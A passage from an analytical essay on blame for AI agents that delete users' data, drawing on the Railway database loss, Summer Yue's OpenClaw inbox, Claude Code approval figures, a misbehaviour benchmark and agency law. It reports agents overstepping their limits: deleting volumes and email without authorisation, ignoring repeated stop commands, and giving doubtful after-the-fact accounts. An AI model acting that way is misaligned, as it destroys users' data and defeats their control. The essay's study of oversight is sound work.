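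Abdelwahab's statement that the right scope existed is also doubtful. Railway's three kinds of token limit where a token works, but the documentation doesn't list any limit on what it can do there. Crane presumably needed to manage domains for his live services, so even the narrowest suitable token would have had to work in the live environment, where, as far as the documentation shows, it could also have deleted a volume. Railway also lets users approve specific permissions, but it designed that system for outside apps acting on a user's behalf. A careful customer who picked the narrowest token might well have lost the same database. If so, the critics' second premise is wrong about the choice of token.

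That argument holds for two other precautions Crane could have taken. If he had kept the token off the developer's machine, the agent wouldn't have found it, and if he had kept a recent backup with another company, the deletion would have been only a nuisance. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, the user sungkhum asked whether the company would change its system. One person replied that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did", and added that keys with limited scope would be nice.

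Crane doesn't say whether he had turned off Cursor's approval requests for commands, and that omission may be the critics' strongest evidence. If he had, he made a more deliberate choice than any he made about the token. His account isn't neutral, since he had already contacted lawyers, and it contradicts itself in places. He quotes Cooper's public reply but later complains that Cooper hasn't responded publicly. Some of his critics were careless with the facts too. One summed up the story as a man giving unpredictable software root access, although even Railway says that the agent found the token on the machine and that Railway's own process had led the user to create one that was too broad.

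Crane wanted Railway to require confirmation, for instance by having the customer type the volume's name. Several programmers answered that an agent would simply type it. One described a better version he had built, in which a dangerous request first returns a list of what it would delete, which a person can review, and a code that works only for that deletion. Railway instead announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that deletions requested by a program would become final only after 48 hours, as deletions through its website already did. This delay protects a customer who picked the wrong token, and would also protect one whose agent guessed wrong with the right token.

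### How a permission comes to be set

Many permissions come from defaults. When Auto mode became Claude Code's default on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans in August 2026, people who had never picked a mode got a notice and were switched to it. People who had picked one kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

Employers also choose permission settings. Administrators can set the default mode for a whole organisation or turn off Auto mode. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made Auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. After a deletion, an investigator might find that two programmers were using the same mode, one because she had read about it and wanted it, the other because her company had set it.

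Users add other permissions gradually, one click at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without a request. Many of these rules allow any Python program. A user might add one after repeated requests to run a test script, and it looks narrow. But a Python program can delete files or start any other command, so Anthropic considers the rule practically equivalent to allowing everything. The user who added it wanted to stop answering requests about Python and may never have considered whether the agent should be able to delete her database.

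Some permission settings are much more clearly the user's choice. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval requests. One way to turn it on is to type the option "--dangerously-skip-permissions", whose name includes a warning.

### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's own figures suggest that a user who approves an agent's request may not have made the deliberate choice that the critics assume. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. The company calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

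The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. If one request in 500 were dangerous, a user who read every request and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.8%. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that people do read when they are asked about the whole job. But someone can reject a plan because it is dull or mistaken, so the two rates don't directly compare how well people spot danger.

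Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The Auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

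Anthropic published these results to justify a product change, and the testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably do better, but she would have to do much better before her approval showed that she had weighed the command. Blaming a tester for approving the command would achieve little by James Reason's substitution test, since more than six in seven testers approved it, and about nineteen in twenty did late in a session.

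Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work, and another model graded the harm.

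In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A user who follows the default and loses a database can therefore expect someone to quote that advice to her, even though the default exists because people review so badly.

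Anthropic's rules for the classifier set a stricter standard for consent than many of the user's critics do. Under the rules, whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches", for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. By that standard, the programmer who asked for a clean-up of old files had not authorised the loss of .env.old, even if her settings allowed it.

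### Rules in the prompt and limits in the tools

Testing which changes restrain an agent can also show whether users control the permissions that matter. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 7,400 small jobs from 115 real code repositories, such as completing a function, moving code to another file or running a test. They scored 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including deleting files without being asked, changing unrelated files and altering the computer's setup.

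They then tried several remedies with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses, smolagents and OpenHands. One was a set of "Permission Rules". These are instructions in the prompt, such as a reminder to inspect the relevant files first, and nothing enforces them. Another was a set of five specialised tools, including one that can change only the body of a single function. The last, CODE-KIT, uses a second model to pick only the rules and tools that suit each job.

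| Remedy | Average misbehaviour, smolagents | Average misbehaviour, OpenHands | Unrequested deletions, smolagents | Unrequested deletions, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77% | 18.19% | 3.33% | 7.00% |
| Permission rules in the prompt | 13.02% | 17.04% | 5.00% | 4.50% |
| Specialised tools | 10.54% | 15.79% | 3.17% | 5.67% |
| Rules and tools chosen for each job | 6.11% | 12.31% | 2.50% | 4.39% |

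On average, written rules made almost no difference, new tools helped somewhat, and the tailored combination reduced misbehaviour by 52% in one harness and 32% in the other. Do and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misuse the tools they have, and that better prompting won't fix this.

That claim is too strong for deletions. The averages also count syntax errors, unfinished jobs and failures to read the right files, which are not the out-of-scope actions at issue here. Written rules alone reduced unrequested deletions in OpenHands almost as much as the full combination did, but deletions rose under the same rules in smolagents. Deletions were so rare that some of these differences may be chance, and the model dates from 2025. It's fairer to say that written rules had inconsistent effects, while the tailored combination improved every column of the table.

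CODE-KIT achieved less in OpenHands partly because the agent could still use the ordinary file editor and the command line, where the specialised tools did not restrict it. The same thing happened at PocketOS, where Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours but an older route that was still available did not.

Do and colleagues also tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy and blocks those that break it. They wrote policies for each type of job, so that an agent asked to delete one file could delete only that file. They don't report a rate of unrequested deletions under Progent, because the policies already restrict which files the agent can delete. But the policies couldn't prevent unwanted changes inside a file the agent was allowed to edit. A token that works only in the live environment has the same weakness, since it keeps the agent from changing anything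 outside that environment but doesn't prevent unwanted changes within it.

A user can add written rules to her prompt in a minute, but replacing an agent's file editor or enforcing a policy on every tool call is usually work for the agent vendor, and sometimes for a skilled employer. Blaming the user for weak permissions therefore often means blaming her for the part of the system she was least able to change.

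### When a setting shows a decision

An investigator needs more than the settings file to determine whether a permission setting was the user's choice. The investigator also needs to know who set it, what the screen showed at the time, and whether a narrower option would have let the user do the job.

Grigorev's decision to turn off approval requests meets all of these criteria. A user who turns on full access after reading what it does has also accepted that the agent will act without asking, and her critics can reasonably hold her to that. But she has accepted only the risks that a sensible person would expect from the description. A user who lets an agent edit a project without asking hasn't thereby agreed to let it search the computer for a forgotten token.

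An approval counts as a decision if the request made clear what the user would lose and she hadn't already answered nearly two hundred others that day. "Delete the live database and all its backups?" would make the loss clear, but a long command containing a volume's identification number would not, unless she happened to know which volume it was.

A default permission setting that nobody has changed is mainly the vendor's choice. It becomes partly the user's if she knew about it and had a workable alternative, which is more likely for an engineer who configures cloud systems for a living than for someone who installed an agent last week. If her employer fixed the setting, the choice was the employer's, and she may not have been able to change it.

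The public evidence isn't enough to classify Amazon's role, because nobody outside the company knows who configured it or why. Crane's token is easier to classify. On the morning of 24 April, he would have said it was for changing web addresses. He had decided to let a program do that and to keep the token in a file, and he can fairly be criticised for where he kept it. But the token could delete his company's data because of how Railway had built its tokens.

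## Whether the user could have known what to write

Even if one more sentence in the prompt would very probably have saved the data, it is fair to blame the user for leaving it out only if she could have known beforehand that she needed it. Hindsight bias makes that need look easier to foresee than it was.

The programmer with the eight-word request would have to know that the agent might delete files as well as list or move them. She would also need to know which limits it would work out for itself, so that she could write down the rest. In a long session, she would have to know how long her instruction stays in the text the model receives. Once the agent was running, she would have to recognise the signs that something had gone wrong and know how to stop the agent.

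The user could learn some of this by reading. It's harder to learn which limits an agent will infer, since the same model can overstep far more often in one harness than in another.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alignment is the field concerned with whether AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to email and other services. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, so she tried it on her real one.

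Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts about what happened. She had told the agent to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to". But her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the session, a step called compaction. According to Yue, the agent lost her original instruction during compaction.

Her screenshots show the agent planning to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

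Her instruction clearly prohibited what the agent did. The critics' better point was that she had given it only in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that such an instruction is likely to disappear sooner or later, whereas text in the file MEMORY.md survives compaction. After the deletion, the agent said it would add her request as a permanent rule.

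Yue needed to know how long the agent would retain an instruction, and she couldn't have learned that from her tests if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. If she had run the agent 30 times without trouble, the failure rate on small inboxes could still have been nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. She would have learned almost nothing about how the agent behaves on an inbox large enough to trigger compaction.

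She also didn't know how to stop it. Other users told her that OpenClaw aborts its work if it receives a message containing only the word "stop", and PC Gamer reproduces one of their posts. Two of her messages contained "stop" along with other words. If those users were right, her messages failed because of a distinction that no human assistant would have made. Still, someone who hands over a real inbox can reasonably be expected to find out first how to stop the agent.

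The compaction explanation is Yue's own, and it conflicts with Gizmodo's report that the agent later said it remembered the rule and had "violated" it. Like the PocketOS confession, this statement deserves little weight, because Yue's complaint may have reminded the agent of the rule. The screenshots don't show whether the rule was lost in compaction, because they show the chat and not the condensed text the model was working from. If the confession was accurate, saving the rule in a file might not have helped, because the agent disregarded a rule it already had.

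A programmer on X asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she replied, explaining that she "got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks". Futurism's *Safety Last* describes another post in which she said the agent had gained her trust on less important email. She blamed herself for assuming that the test results would carry over, and did not mention poor wording.

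Other users might have foreseen this even though Yue, an alignment specialist, did not. Alignment research is mostly about how models behave, while compaction is a feature of the harness. Tom's Hardware says anyone who has had a long chat with a bot will have noticed its memory fading, so a heavy user of chatbots might have known more about this danger than Yue did.

Her case is better evidence against the claim that only a careless person would have missed the danger. She had started with a low-stakes inbox and told the agent to wait for her approval, which many critics recommend.

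### Thirty-one newcomers

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, compared what companies promise with what new users understand. They collected 102 products marketed to the general public as AI agents and sorted their advertised uses into three groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides or websites, and research and advice.

They then chose one simple task from each group: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. They watched 31 people attempt two tasks each, using Manus or OpenAI's Operator, which is now part of ChatGPT. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before.

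Most participants completed the tasks reasonably well and liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, average ratings for each combination of task and agent ranged from about 70 to 91. But many participants didn't know how much detail a prompt needed or what the agent would do with it. Shome and colleagues call these participants' hesitant experiments "prompt gambling". Some wrote a very detailed first prompt to keep the agent from going astray. Others typed only the first step, planning to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task.

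Both approaches are reasonable guesses about how to instruct an unfamiliar machine. One participant said that something obvious to a person may not be obvious to the AI, "so it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had failed. Some blamed their computer's security settings or their own mistakes. One said that not noticing "could just be my own ignorance". Another wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails".

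The errors were stalled jobs, not lost data. Each task lasted only 20 minutes, so the study shows what people understand at first, not after a month. The high ratings still matter for blame, because a user who likes an agent and has seen it finish several easy jobs has little reason to suspect that she has misunderstood how it works.

### Failures that are hard to notice

Experience helps less than one might expect. Mittal and colleagues sorted the failures in their Reddit posts into 23 kinds, in a scheme they call MANDATE. They asked their 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant sort, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. But after participants read short scenarios, at least one reported having experienced each kind. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery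 or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unaided.

This is a serious problem for the third premise, because someone writing a prompt has no list of scenarios in front of her. She may know that agents sometimes go beyond their task, and would say so if asked, but she may not think of it while typing a request to tidy a folder.

Each participant also rated five kinds of failure from 1 to 5 for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Across the 23 kinds, the more serious people thought a failure was, the harder they tended to expect it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The serious and hard-to-notice group included bypassing a security control, which averaged 4.24 for seriousness, and taking a consequential action without asking (Mittal and colleagues' example is deleting files).

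Participants rated written scenarios, so this doesn't show how often people miss these failures in practice. The two ratings may also not be independent, since a user can stop a failure she notices at once, which is a good reason to rate it less serious. But if participants' expectations were even roughly right, people who say "she should have been watching" expect the most of users in the cases where the damage is worst. Approval fatigue makes it even harder for users to keep watching.

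People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than people who only thought it plausible, and about half a point easier to notice. They were also more willing to delegate again. Perhaps they had learned what to look for. But users can't report failures they never noticed, so the first group's answers describe only the failures they had caught.

After a failure, users most often planned to change their instructions in future (36% of their longer-term remedies). When the agent had exceeded its authority, they tended to suggest changing its permissions. One participant set explicit limits, added an automatic check, and reviewed the agent's changes instead of trusting its summary. Experienced users evidently think better wording is worth trying, but they learned what to add from an earlier failure.

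### What vendors promise and what they warn about

A new user probably gets her expectations of a product from the company that offers it. Eight days before he quoted Yue's posts, Willison (2026) quoted Kris Marszalek, the founder of ai.com, advertising a version of OpenClaw as "easy to use without any technical skills" and as having stronger security for users' data. Willison suspected the product did not exist yet, since visitors could only reserve a name.

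Yue wasn't using ai.com's version. Her critics recommended precautions such as putting lasting rules in MEMORY.md and sending "stop" as a message on its own. Someone without technical skills is unlikely to know about either, so ai.com would have to build equivalent protections into its product to keep its promise. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, as saying that OpenClaw "shouldn't feel safe for most people".

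Anthropic's guide to Claude Code contains both the reassurance about imperfect prompts and the warning about lost instructions. A new user can use the reassurance on the first day but may not need the warning until weeks later, when a session grows long enough for instructions to be lost.

The warning supports the critics' case, because a Claude Code user who read it could have known about the danger Yue describes. Whether it is reasonable to expect her to have read it depends on how prominent it is. A notice that appears when the harness condenses a session would be much stronger grounds for blame than a paragraph in a guide.

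Users also hear enthusiastic accounts of agents, such as a viral post by Peter Diamandis that Goldman contrasts with Yue's experience. Diamandis described waking up to find that his agent had done eight hours of work overnight. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the steps are independent and the agent never corrects a mistake, all 20 will go right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Agents correct some mistakes, so the real figure may be higher, but a user who has watched single steps go well would probably guess much closer to 95%.

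### Morris's objection to prompting

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, doubts that ordinary users should have to write prompts. In *Prompting Considered Harmful*, Morris (2024) argues that prompting began as a way for engineers to test and debug models and later became the normal way for everyone to use them.

A prompt resembles ordinary language, so people naturally write it as they would speak to a colleague. But a colleague also uses tone and context to work out what the speaker wants, and asks when something is unclear. According to Morris, small changes in wording or punctuation that a person would ignore can substantially change a model's output. Output also varies by chance and with model updates, so users can't easily learn from experience because a prompt that worked last month may not work today.

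Morris suggests that menus and templates might suit some users better, because people can recognise an option without thinking of it themselves. This fits the finding that experienced users recognised many more failures than they could recall. A checkbox labelled "may delete files" would remind the programmer of the danger while she could still prevent it. But such menus couldn't cover everything, and neither can a list of prohibitions in a prompt.

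Morris's examples come mainly from image generators and chatbots, and models may have become better at following plain requests since 2024. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues studied, failures to follow instructions or an expected procedure fell from 31% of all reported failures to 21% over 18 months, although part of that drop could be due to an increase in other complaints. Carrigan argues in *Why prompting should not be our focus when teaching students about AI* that prompting is no longer a crucial skill because chatbots increasingly infer what people want.

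If Carrigan is right, users need less skill to get a good answer from a chatbot. Better inference would also reduce mistakes by an agent that can delete things, but the user would be less able to predict from her own words what the agent was going to do, because it would fill in more for itself.

### Pilots have to qualify

To fly an A320 for an airline, a pilot needs a licence and a type rating, a separate qualification for that type of aircraft, and must pass regular checks. This training matters for blame because it teaches pilots how the aircraft behaves and leaves a record of what they should know. At Cali, investigators could judge the crew against the airline's own procedures, which existed before the crash. No comparable standard exists for most people who use AI agents.

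Pilots also practise failures in a simulator, where instructors can deliberately cause an engine fire or a faulty reading. Yue's test inbox served a similar purpose, but nobody had set up any failures in it. Agents also change more quickly than aircraft. After Claude Code switched to Auto mode, many users could no longer rely on what they had learned about when it would ask for approval.

This weakens the case for blaming users, since it's unfair to expect someone to know what nobody taught her. Defenders of user responsibility can reply that nobody made her use the agent on valuable data. A person who borrows a chainsaw without learning how to use it can't excuse an accident by saying she didn't know it could kick back. A user who knew she didn't understand the agent but still connected it to the only copy of something important was careless. Devitt's exception for people who kept themselves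 ignorant supports this reply.

This is a good argument, but it works only if the user knew how little she understood. Many of Shome and colleagues' participants did not realise when the agent had failed, and a company that advertises its product as needing no technical skills encourages users to think they know enough. It's also unclear how much preparation would have been enough. Yue had more relevant knowledge than most people and had tested the agent for weeks.

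Even where the argument succeeds, it supports a different criticism from "you should have prompted better". Yue could have seen the risk without knowing about compaction, as long as she knew that agents sometimes disregard instructions and that deleted email can be hard to recover. But knowing this wouldn't have helped her decide what to write, because she had already prohibited what the agent did. It would have been a reason to keep a copy of her email, or to give the agent permission to read messages but not delete them.

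### When publicity makes a danger foreseeable

Some of that general knowledge was public by February 2026. Seven months earlier, Replit's chief executive had responded publicly to the loss of Jason Lemkin's database. Someone who works on AI alignment could reasonably be expected to know about incidents like this.

Yue's own case then became one of the best known. Fortune (2026) reported that for one day in February she was the most talked-about person at Meta. The OECD added the deletion to its AI incidents monitor as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article asked why the story was in every news outlet that covers AI.

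Publicity like this makes a danger foreseeable to a user if she would probably have come across the story, it closely matches what she is about to do, and it explains the cause well enough for her to act on it. These conditions would all hold for an engineer who followed AI news and connected OpenClaw to a full inbox in March 2026, relying on a chat message to restrain it. They probably wouldn't hold for a dentist's receptionist who had signed up for an "easy" version. The people who make or sell OpenClaw have even less excuse than the engineer, because they can be expected to follow news about their own product.

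A story about deleted email also gives little warning about other tasks. The law professor who asked an agent to renumber pages could have read everything about Yue's inbox and seen no connection. Stories go out of date too, and a user who hears that a vendor has fixed a problem can reasonably rely on that until she hears otherwise. News coverage rarely mentions how many people used the same agent without trouble, so readers can learn that a danger exists but not how likely it is.

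By October 2026, the programmer has had 15 months to come across stories about agents deleting data. A critic can fairly expect her to know that an agent might delete something she needs during a clean-up, and to ask for a list first or keep a copy. But she could not have learned from those stories that .env.old was in her folder.

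## Where responsibility for a misread instruction should sit

By October 2026 the programmer could have known that an agent might delete something she needed. A critic still has to show that preventing this was her job, because people often know about dangers that somebody else has a duty to remove. An airline passenger may know that ice on the wings can make a plane crash, but she isn't at fault if the crew takes off without clearing it.

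### The case for the user and her employer

The user picks the task, gives the agent access to her files and benefits if the work goes well. She is also best placed to know what her files are worth, since nobody at the agent vendor can tell from the name .env.old that the file is the only copy. And if someone else paid for every loss, she would have less reason to back up her files.

*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) makes a similar case about the organisation that deploys an agent. Park compares an agent without written limits to a well-educated recruit sent into the field without guidance, who doesn't know which systems are off limits and fills gaps in the instructions by guessing. Park wants the organisation to write each agent a job description covering its mission, authority, reference material and the criteria for judging its work. Without one, if the agent causes an accident, it's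 unclear whether the model reasoned badly or the manager failed to set limits.

This works better against an employer than against an individual user. Park's two worked examples are an agent that arranges business travel and one that manages industrial equipment. In both, a company sets up the agent once for a recurring job. The programmer types a new request every few minutes and can't write a job description for each. Park's design also doesn't rely on the document alone. Software checks whether each action had the intended effect, and a person confirms choices such as the final itinerary. Someone other than the user will usually have to build those checks.

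Another argument for holding users responsible is that people are entitled to have their instructions carried out. In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to have Barclays send £700,000 of her family's savings to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. She later argued that the bank should have refused because it had grounds to suspect fraud. The UK Supreme Court rejected this in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), holding that a bank acts as its customer's agent when it makes a payment and must promptly carry out an instruction the customer has authorised, however unwise it is. Many users likewise want an AI agent to carry out their instructions without arguing, as when a programmer types "delete the staging database".

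But the bank's duty is strict in both directions, so it can't take money from a customer's account for a payment she did not authorise. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a user would bear the loss from a deletion she had clearly ordered, and the company behind the agent would bear the loss from an action outside her instructions. Lemkin, Crane and Yue had not ordered the deletions they suffered, so the rule would favour them.

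### The case for the vendors

A user who loses a folder knows about one failure, while the vendor can learn about failures across all its customers and test a change on thousands of runs before releasing it. The vendor also has much influence over when the agent asks the user questions, for instance through notes like the ones Pu and colleagues tested, which the user may never see.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) argues that developers can change how much responsibility falls on users by changing how much supervision they expect from them. It uses two car crashes from 2016 that the philosopher Sven Nyholm discusses. In the first, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Assuming Tesla had told the driver to supervise the car and be ready to take over, it could make sense to hold him accountable. In the second,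 a self-driving Google car hit a bus. Assuming the person inside could not supervise the car, and Google's staff monitored and updated it, Google was at least partly responsible.

By that reasoning, Anthropic took on some responsibility when it made Auto mode the default, because its classifier took over a check that users had been doing. But a company could also use this reasoning to avoid responsibility, by telling its users to watch everything. Porter and colleagues rule this out by requiring that a person be able to perform a duty in practice. Their example is a driver who has to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly, which is unrealistic whatever she agreed to when she switched it on.

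*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July report for the research institute Data & Society, found much the same problem with AI agents. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT, it told users, "you're always in control". Passi and Singh reply that a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They think a person can intervene effectively only if she knows what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and has real control over it.

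Scientists in a computational biology laboratory tested coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to label the steps of a walking fly. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the graph looks plausible, so a scientist could catch the mismatch between the labels and the fly's movements only if she already knew where to look.

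Members of the laboratory also argued about how much to put in a prompt. With a short prompt, the agent had to make its own assumptions about method, while a long one could leave it little to work out. In one small trial the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run, which surprised the scientist who ran it. Passi and Singh conclude that asking users to spell out every important detail defeats the purpose of delegating, and that users can't solve the problem by prompting better or supervising more.

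They divide the work between builders, meaning the companies that make agents, and deployers, meaning the organisations that use them:

| Who | What Passi and Singh recommend |
|---|---|
| Builders | Let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it |
| Builders | Provide detailed settings for limiting an agent, and explain what each one does |
| Builders | Show an expert the detailed record, and a novice alerts and a simple summary |
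| Deployers | Insist on access to logs and on independent review before adopting an agent |
| Deployers | Give whoever supervises the agent the time, training and authority to stop it |
| Deployers | Add checks by teams and by the organisation, so that supervision doesn't rest on one user |

The evidence for these recommendations is limited. The fieldwork comes from one laboratory, whose scientists study agents for a living, and nobody has tested whether organisations that follow the advice lose less data. The recommendation about logs is the easiest to defend, because without the logs nobody can check any of the four premises after an incident.

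Vendors' own decisions also suggest that they don't see staying within scope as purely the user's job. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If careful prompting were enough to prevent this, OpenAI could have released the model with a prompting guide. The company was probably more worried about harm to outsiders than about customers' files, because its agents had already reached other organisations' systems in several incidents. But it still treated the model's failure to stay within scope as a reason not to release it.

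### What agency law does with an ambiguous order

Courts have long dealt with human agents who misread instructions. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. In 1864 a Liverpool merchant named Livingston wrote to a firm of agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. They could buy only about 400 tons within his price limit, so they shipped that. Livingston refused it because he had wanted a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. The agents had thought they could send the sugar in several shipments.

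In *Ireland v. Livingston* (April 1872), the House of Lords ruled for the agents. Lord Chelmsford held that if an order can equally well bear two meanings and the agent honestly acts on one of them, the principal can't disown the result by saying he meant the other. Courts in other countries adopted the rule, including the High Court of Australia in *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906). In 1935, the Supreme Court of Colorado stated that if the agent's reading was reasonable, the principal, not the agent, bears the loss.

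*Majeed v. Weiss*, a 1921 case from Ceylon, applied the rule to an agent who went one step beyond his instructions. A London merchant had telegraphed his agent to get a seller to renew an expired offer. The agent thought he was also supposed to accept the renewed offer, and did so. According to the headnote, the court held the merchant to the contract.

Later judges narrowed the rule that whoever writes an ambiguous order bears the loss, so it supports blaming the prompt less than it first appears to. In 1983, in a dispute between two banks, the English judge Robert Goff held that an agent who relies on his own reading must have acted reasonably. If the ambiguity is obvious and there is time, he may have to ask the principal what was meant, especially now that communication is easy. A letter from Mauritius took weeks to reach Liverpool, whereas a coding agent can immediately ask the programmer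 sitting in front of the screen.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, has a similar test. Under its wording, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), an agent may do what the principal asked for and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to it. The agent must read the instructions as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and anything the agent has noticed. In the casebook's example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense but not a games console.

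*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law gives agents this implied authority because they often have to act without complete instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) expects AI agents to need the same kind of discretion, and notes that the Restatement sometimes requires an agent to seek clarification. It adds that answering questions takes the principal's time, which reduces the benefit of having an agent.

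These rules would treat the two files in the programmer's clean-up differently. A human assistant could reasonably treat the scratch file as an old file and delete it without asking. But he would probably know that files with names like .env.old tend to contain credentials, and she could answer a question about it in ten seconds. Deleting .env.old without asking would therefore be hard to defend, even though the same eight words covered both files. The actions of Crane's agent are even harder to defend, because searching an unrelated file for a token and deleting a volume were neither necessary nor incidental to a routine job in a test environment.

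But agency law also protects third parties who deal with an agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses this, and adds that their rights depend largely on what they know about the agent's relationship with the principal. In *Majeed v. Weiss*, the test was whether a reasonable businessman would have accepted the agent's assurance that he had his principal's authority. Railway could argue that Crane's token was such an assurance. Crane could reply that Railway had designed the token and knew better than he did how little it revealed about what he wanted done.

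### Where the analogy fails

Agency law decides whether a loss falls on the principal or on the agent. An AI agent has no money and, as Porter and colleagues note, no legal duties, so protecting it from a claim accomplishes nothing. Treating the vendor as the agent doesn't quite work either. Livingston's agents had agreed to buy sugar for him, whereas a vendor supplies a product that users apply to tasks the vendor knows nothing about. Its terms also generally don't promise to look after a user's interests the way a human agent must.

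Good faith is also hard to establish when the agent is a model. A court can ask a sugar merchant what he thought the letter meant, check his answer against his other letters and decide whether he is honest. Asking a model produces more text, which has the same problems as the "confessions" that victims publish.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) objects more broadly to managing AI agents with concepts made for people. It argues that progressive discipline and chains of accountability presuppose a person who persists over time and has a stake in what happens to her. A human agent who loses a client's money may remember it for the rest of her career. A deployed model's weights stay the same after an incident, and although the software around it may store a note, the next user's session starts without that experience. The paper concludes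 that people can't count on the agent to restrain itself, so they must build restraint into the surrounding system. This is a conceptual analysis that doesn't test its conclusion, but the conclusion fits what Replit and Railway did after their incidents.

Livingston's agents misread one letter, but a model that tends to treat "old files" as permission to delete credentials may do so for thousands of users in the same week. Only the companies that make the model and the harness can correct that tendency for all of them.

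### "Use error" instead of "user error"

Medical device makers faced a similar argument about people who pressed the wrong button on an infusion pump. The international standard for medical device usability, IEC 62366-1, avoids the term "user error". It defines a "use error" as something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result other than what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The definition applies whether or not the user was careless. The US Food and Drug Administration uses the same term in its 2016 guidance on human factors.

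Under the standard, the manufacturer has to describe who will use the device, where and for what, then identify the mistakes these people could foreseeably make and the harm that could follow. It should first try to remove the danger through the design, then add protective features such as an alarm. It should rely on the weakest remedies, training and warnings in the manual, only for the danger that remains.

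The manufacturer must then test the finished device with people like those who will use it. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, with no more training than real users would receive. When a participant makes a mistake, the testers should ask her what she thought was happening. They have to work out whether the design contributed and whether changing it would reduce the risk.

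The standard still leaves room to blame users. It separates use error from "abnormal use", a deliberate departure from normal use that the manufacturer can't reasonably prevent through further changes to the interface. A nurse who misreads a crowded display has made a use error, but disabling an alarm because it annoys her may be abnormal use, unless the alarm sounded so often that disabling it was foreseeable.

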